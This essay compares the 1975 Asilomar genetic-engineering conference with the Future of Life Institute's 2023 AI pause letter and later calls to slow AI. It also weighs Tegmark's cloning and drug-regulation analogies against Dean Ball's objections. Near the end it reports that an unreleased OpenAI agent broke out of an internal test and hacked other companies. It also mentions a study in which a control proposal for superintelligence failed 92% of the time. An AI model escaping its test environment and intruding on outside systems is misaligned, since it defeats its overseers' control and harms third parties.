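Berg set out the main objection to repeating the 1975 conference in a 2008 essay in *Nature*, 15 years before FLI's letter. According to Quartz's summary, he recalled that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could therefore meet and speak freely, whereas economic self-interest now complicated many questions in science. He warned that once company scientists dominated a field, it would be too late for this approach. He also thought that a conference seeking consensus among today's more contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation", as quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Berg was not writing about AI, but by his test FLI was late, because companies already trained all the leading models in 2023.

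The contrast with 1975 is real, but less sharp than Berg's account suggests. Cohen and Boyer's universities applied for a patent on their technique in 1974. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn this a few weeks before the meeting, and if the news had come out, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. But the money was still to come, as Genentech, the first large company built on recombinant DNA, did not exist until 1976.

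FLI replied that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the AI field is too big. Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1975. In 2023, perhaps even fewer companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. FLI also believed that the companies would welcome a pause but feared losing ground to each other, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. But Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought a pause was unlikely because the companies did not trust one another to stop.

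Biologists also doubted that the 1975 meeting could be repeated. About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for its fiftieth anniversary. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Michigan Public that the field had once been tiny enough to keep "under control", but that a meeting like the first was now hard to imagine because the tools had become cheap and widespread. Cobb, who took part, reports that the participants could not adopt a position on each of the five themes. Instead they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of those present, compared with 90% for FLI's 2017 principles. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, complains that the conference neither issued a joint statement nor suggested a moratorium, and blames economic interests.

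Imperiale's reason does not apply to the pause letter, because training the largest AI models was neither cheap nor widespread, but Cobb's reason does. He concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and he names AI as a case where large financial interests have made it "already too late to do much to restrict development". Yet he also insists that no technology is inevitable and that calling for a ban may be perfectly sensible.

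FLI's answer to commercial pressure was for governments to intervene if the companies could not enact a pause quickly. Governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", it wrote, because decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This departs from the Asilomar model, in which scientists draft the first rules, and many of the biologists in 1975 were trying to keep legislators out. Involving governments also partly answers Blue and Hogan's complaint about experts setting the agenda. The public seems to have been receptive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which about 60% supported the six-month pause. But government intervention would not remove the difficulty Berg raised, since governments would then have had to overrule the same companies.

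### Which dangers

Berg and the biologists who signed with him worried about a specific accident, in which new DNA might spread from a laboratory strain of *E. coli* to people, animals and plants. Researchers could test the steps, and by 1977 they had largely ruled out such an accident for the standard strain. No single experiment or barrier could deal with all the risks FLI raised in 2023. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, risk losing control of civilisation, or let machines flood them with propaganda.

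The biologists' evidence was not much better than FLI's, however, since they too were acting on a risk nobody had demonstrated. According to an essay excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, a fairly specific worry also soon became a proxy for political, social and even spiritual ones in both cases. But the biologists agreed enough about the danger to know what to measure.

Some of the researchers whose work FLI cited thought it had chosen the wrong dangers. The first paper in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argued that the real harms are already happening and come from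 the people and corporations deploying automated systems, so regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In passages quoted by PC Gamer, they agreed with some of FLI's proposals but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", and rejected the idea that society's "only choice is how fast to run".

Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors' support for the letter. FLI pointed to its work on the EU's AI Act and on autonomous weapons, and said that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power also needed attention. The letter calls for watermarking and for liability when AI causes harm, both of which would apply to existing systems. But FLI explicitly exempted products already on the market from the pause, so a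 six-month halt would not have helped people those products were harming.

### What happened afterwards

No laboratory announced a halt in response to the letter, and no government imposed one. Development appeared to accelerate instead, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started an AI company within months. OpenAI built successors to GPT-4 and had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

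By mid-2026, people inside AI companies were asking for something similar. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced models signed a public letter asking the US government to develop tools for slowing AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. In one respect this letter is closer to the 1974 letter than FLI's was, because its signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down, but they did not commit to using the tools they asked for.

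In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On the 12th the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes) reports that Amodei's appeal included his own company. These reports support FLI's guess in 2023 that the companies would like to slow down if they could do it together.

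Endorsing a slower pace falls well short of stopping. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, saw other forces still pushing for acceleration, and one expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Nolan (2026), in *As the AI industry calls for help to "pace" AI development*, had already asked in July whether OpenAI had paused some of its work. Even if it had, FLI had asked for a public and verifiable pause by all the key companies.

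Some of FLI's other demands have fared better. The letter called for new regulators dedicated to AI and for the tracking of highly capable systems. The European Union now has an AI Office, and its AI Act requires developers to notify the authorities when the computation used to train a model passes a set threshold, much as FLI's FAQ had suggested for the pause. FLI announced in its September 2026 newsletter that the EU was enforcing the act. But in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability that FLI had supported.

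FLI had also wanted independent outside experts to rigorously audit and oversee the laboratories' safety protocols. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a framework for evaluating the most advanced models and giving early access to them. Transformer describes the framework as voluntary.

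## Max Tegmark's comparisons with human cloning and drug regulation

Tegmark continued to cite human cloning and germline editing after the pause letter, and he also began comparing AI with medicines. He uses cloning to argue that people can refuse a technology outright, even when it would make someone rich. He also argues that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to show that a potentially dangerous product is safe before they sell it.

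Tegmark discussed the letter on Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023. According to a machine-generated summary, Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, he said that biologists had paused gene editing in the 1970s partly for fear of losing control over our species, and that China had jailed a scientist for cloning humans. The scientist was presumably He Jiankui, who edited embryos but did not clone anyone. The software that produced the summary may have introduced the error.

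Within months of the cloning comparison, Tegmark also compared AI with medicines. He told TIME in 2023 that governments should "follow biotech's example" and have experts at an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines, decide whether companies could launch potentially dangerous products. That October he took the idea to the US Senate. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked Congress to require independent audits and a licence before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose system. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and nobody would get a licence for "uncontrollable AI", by which he meant superintelligence, until the country could be "absolutely certain" that it had adequate protocols.

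In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tegmark returned to cloning when he explained the statement in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He asked his interviewer to imagine the money to be made from a million improved copies of him, then asked how many clones he had met in the street. Tegmark told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that cloning "became so stigmatized it just didn't happen", as quoted in Blaze Media's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (2025).

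Since then, he has relied more on the comparison with drug regulation. At an MIT symposium in 2026, transcribed in Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI*, he proposed an AI "clinical trial" run by outside evaluators. He said a company that expected to fail because its model contained too much information about virology would leave the subject out of the training data and sell a special version to the few laboratories that needed it. In July, he complained in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that a health inspector could stop him from selling sandwiches but not from releasing superintelligent robots.

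### Cloning and the claim that AI is inevitable

Tegmark uses the cloning argument to answer people who think that someone will build any technology that brings enough profit and power. He assumes that cloning people or editing their descendants' DNA was feasible, that it would have been very profitable, and that people held back anyway because the idea disgusted them or because they feared losing control over the species. If all three assumptions are true, such technologies are not inevitable, since one exception is enough to refute the claim. The argument doesn't show how likely people are to stop AI or how they would do it.

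Tegmark told The World that scientists and the public rejected cloning after discussion in the 1970s, but his dates are wrong. People discussed human cloning then, but nobody could do it. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. The halt of 1974–75 concerned laboratory work with bacteria and viruses, and the 1975 meeting left the alteration of human genes off its agenda. If the summary of the Fridman interview is accurate, Tegmark attributed the motive for later limits on altering humans to biologists who were worried about infections and cancer. Those biologists wanted to resume their experiments and did so within months, whereas most scientists have never wanted to clone people.

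In a 2015 Stanford Law School blog post, *On Asilomars*, Hank Greely, who directs Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences, looked for successors to the 1975 meeting. He suggested that human reproductive cloning might count as a "partial Asilomar". The scientists who worked on cloning almost universally denounced it, but as far as he could recall, nobody formally called for a moratorium or held a meeting to define the issues. Much of the restriction came from law. Several countries and some American states passed legislation, and the FDA asserted jurisdiction over cloning, which Greely thought was "not entirely obvious". Even so, a determined cloner could have tried it legally in some places abroad, or in the United States after beating the FDA in court.

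A few people said they had tried. A Dr Zavos reported implanting cloned embryos without a successful birth, and a Dr Antinori expected a birth in January 2003. Clonaid, a project associated with the Raelian religious sect, claimed 13 living clones but never let anyone test them. Greely saw no good reason to believe that any of these people had succeeded. Tegmark is right that nobody has met a human clone and that stigma and law played a part, but the failures suggest that cloning a person was also difficult. The profits are doubtful too. Each of his million copies would need a woman to carry it and about two decades to grow up, and he doesn't explain who would pay for them.

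Germline editing is a harder test of the argument, because someone did it. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, and Greely thought the process they wanted might qualify as a third Asilomar. On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist working in China, announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Yangyang Cheng (2019) calls the criticism swift, strong and nearly universal, and suggests that He Jiankui may have relied on secrecy and lies. He received a three-year prison sentence in December 2019, according to news reports listed by the Science History Institute. Prada (2025) reports in *Scientist Jailed for Gene Hacking Babies Says Ethics Are Holding Back Progress* that after his release he complained online that ethics was holding back scientific progress.

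Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, wants a shared culture of responsible use. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*, she says that not everyone agrees but thinks most do. She is probably right, but one dissenter was enough to produce gene-edited children. The dissenter's imprisonment may have deterred others, and the world could withstand one violation. Tegmark thinks it could not withstand one uncontrolled superintelligence. His view therefore implies that AI would need better compliance than germline editing got.

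The commercial pressure is also much greater for AI than it was for human cloning. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the biggest profits from robots would come from replacing human workers. He responds that most people want tools, such as AI that helps cure cancer or drives cars safely, and that these do not require superintelligence. On this view, people could give up superintelligence and lose little of what they want from AI, much as giving up human cloning left the rest of biotechnology intact.

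However, while a biologist knows whether she is trying to clone a person, a company that trains a somewhat better AI model every few months may not know when it has gone from making tools to making superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in late 2025. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball predicts that by roughly 2030 a model will have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and will reason about law and write code better than anyone, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. He asks why such a model would not count as superintelligent.

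Clones had no obvious military use, whereas President Trump described AI as a contest in July 2026, saying "whoever wins with AI is going to win". Tegmark replies that a country cannot win by building something it does not control, and that China's rulers value control too much to allow it. He told Ball that Elon Musk had described warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Communist Party. Tegmark says China issued its first AI rules within a month, but the timing alone does not show that the warning caused them. His other precedent, the deals Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev made about nuclear weapons, is better because the two leaders distrusted each other and both countries badly wanted the weapons.

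The limits on altering humans may not have faced such rivalry yet. Bill Drexel argues in *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* that Americans are worrying about the wrong arms race with China and should pay attention to genetics.

AI may be easier to control in one respect, because its development is easier to detect. He Jiankui's experiment became public only after he had edited the embryos. Training the largest AI models takes buildings full of computers and enormous amounts of power. In his Senate statement, Tegmark called for the government to register large purchases of computing hardware and large training runs. But an inspector who found a data centre would still have to work out whether the model inside was dangerous, whereas a DNA test can expose a false claim of cloning. And once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them.

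### Medicines and proof of safety before sale

Tegmark's argument from medicines starts from the fact that some products can do more harm than their makers could ever pay for. He adds that independent experts can weigh a company's evidence of benefits and harms, and that companies spend heavily on safety when they cannot sell a product until it passes review. If this also applies to AI, the law need not define superintelligence, because a company that cannot show that its system is controllable would get no licence. Since Tegmark believes that nobody can yet show this for superintelligence, licensing would for now amount to a ban.

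His usual example is thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960. He told Ball that it had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. This is wrong. Thalidomide did not go on general sale in the United States at the time, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. Most of the children it harmed were born elsewhere. The true story supports his argument better, because an agency with the power to block drugs protected Americans from one that other countries had allowed.

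In the Senate statement, Tegmark also blames the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on inadequate oversight. He notes that the United States then authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years, and concludes that early regulation protects an industry from such a backlash. This example is less helpful to his case because the reactor already had a federal licence, so the accident also shows that prior approval can miss a serious fault.

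Ball accepts part of the argument. He wants drugs tested before people take them, and he concedes that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases, because a company whose model helped cause a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it paid for the damage. But he would rather put the controls elsewhere, for instance by requiring firms that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen.

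Ball first argued against the prohibition. A ban would need a law that defines superintelligence, and he thought any definition would forbid systems that people want. He also said researchers would have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. If only an approved group could do that, it would have a monopoly, and tyranny is the outcome Ball fears most. Tegmark answered that the law need only list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. Ball said this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not disagree.

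Ball then asked what a company would have to prove. Aviation regulators check positive facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than demanding proof that the plane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark suggested setting a numerical limit on risk and leaving the method to the company. He said a firm that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

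Engineers can make that calculation because they know a lot about how reactors fail. The closest equivalent Tegmark offered for AI was a study he had done with three MIT students. He said a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result is a reason to distrust the proposal, but a licensing agency could not use it to test a particular model.

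Ball worried about politics as much as measurement. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not fear the result, because he expects it would always vote no. But he fears an agency that also considers job losses, since people whose jobs were threatened could use it to block useful systems. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. By July 2026, however, he also wanted companies to show before release that their systems do not drive children to suicide, which is a reasonable requirement but adds to what an agency would have to consider.

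Ball's last complaint was that the FDA relies on trials that measure average results across large populations, even though researchers now know that cancers differ from person to person, and that the businesses built around these trials resist change. He expects an AI agency to lock in today's assumptions in the same way. When Tegmark asked whether he would close the FDA, Ball replied that it needed deep reform. Tegmark took this as agreement, but someone can want to keep an old agency without wanting to copy it. Nathan Labenz, who signed FLI's 2025 statement, has similar doubts. He writes in his introduction to the debate in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that he might accept an FDA for AI if nothing better were available, and that the analogy's popularity supports Ball's view that the statement will be hard to turn into policy.

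Ball prefers the usual American order, in which companies release a technology, courts deal with the harm and standards follow from experience. Tegmark thinks this worked for cars and fire but would be mad for hydrogen bombs. His own account of the FDA supports Ball on how such agencies come about. At MIT, he traced it to public anger over a nineteenth-century syrup that contained enough opioids to kill some babies. But he argues that superintelligence might leave nobody alive to respond to the harm.

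Whether a licensing agency would do more good than harm depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though according to The Cognitive Revolution, he later said he had made that figure up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90% if nobody regulates it. If Ball's estimate is right, the agency's delays and abuses could easily outweigh its benefits, but if Tegmark's is right, almost any delay would be justified.

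Requiring approval before release also would not cover AI systems that cause harm during internal testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI admitted that an unreleased experimental agent had broken out of an internal test and hacked into other companies. Tegmark's Senate proposal did cover such cases, because it called for safety and security checks before training began, but he usually leaves this out when he compares AI companies with drug makers and restaurants. He did tell Democracy Now! that nobody should be allowed to let AI improve itself without human involvement, which he calls "digital gain of function research".

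### From voluntary principles to binding law

FLI has moved towards law in stages. Its 2017 principles were voluntary, and its later pause letter asked governments to step in if AI labs did not pause voluntarily. By October 2023 Tegmark was asking Congress for compulsory licences, though he still described the Asilomar AI Principles as one of the most influential frameworks for governing AI. In June 2026 he welcomed President Trump's order on evaluating advanced models but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Michael Rogers predicted in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* in 2023 that politicians would probably draft the rules for AI, unlike those for genetic engineering.

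Tegmark still expects public opinion to come before legislation. He told Ball that FLI had kept the 2025 statement vague on purpose. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before experts settled how to define it. He hopes that a similar consensus against uncontrolled superintelligence will give politicians a reason to work out the details. In his account, cloning was also stigmatized before it was banned.

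The statement's demand for public buy-in also goes beyond the comparison with medicines, because the FDA evaluates whether a drug is safe and effective without polling the public on whether it should have been invented. Tegmark cites a poll in which only about 5% of Americans wanted a race to build superintelligence. Ball answered that America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and deliberately made new laws hard to pass.

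Scientists still restrain themselves. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who shared the stage with Tegmark at MIT, was one of 38 researchers who warned against making mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. The researchers feared that such organisms would spread through most ecosystems and that human immune systems would not recognise them. Esvelt says people now mostly agree not to make them. He would still have preferred to keep quiet about the danger, because too many people thought mirror life was an awesome idea.
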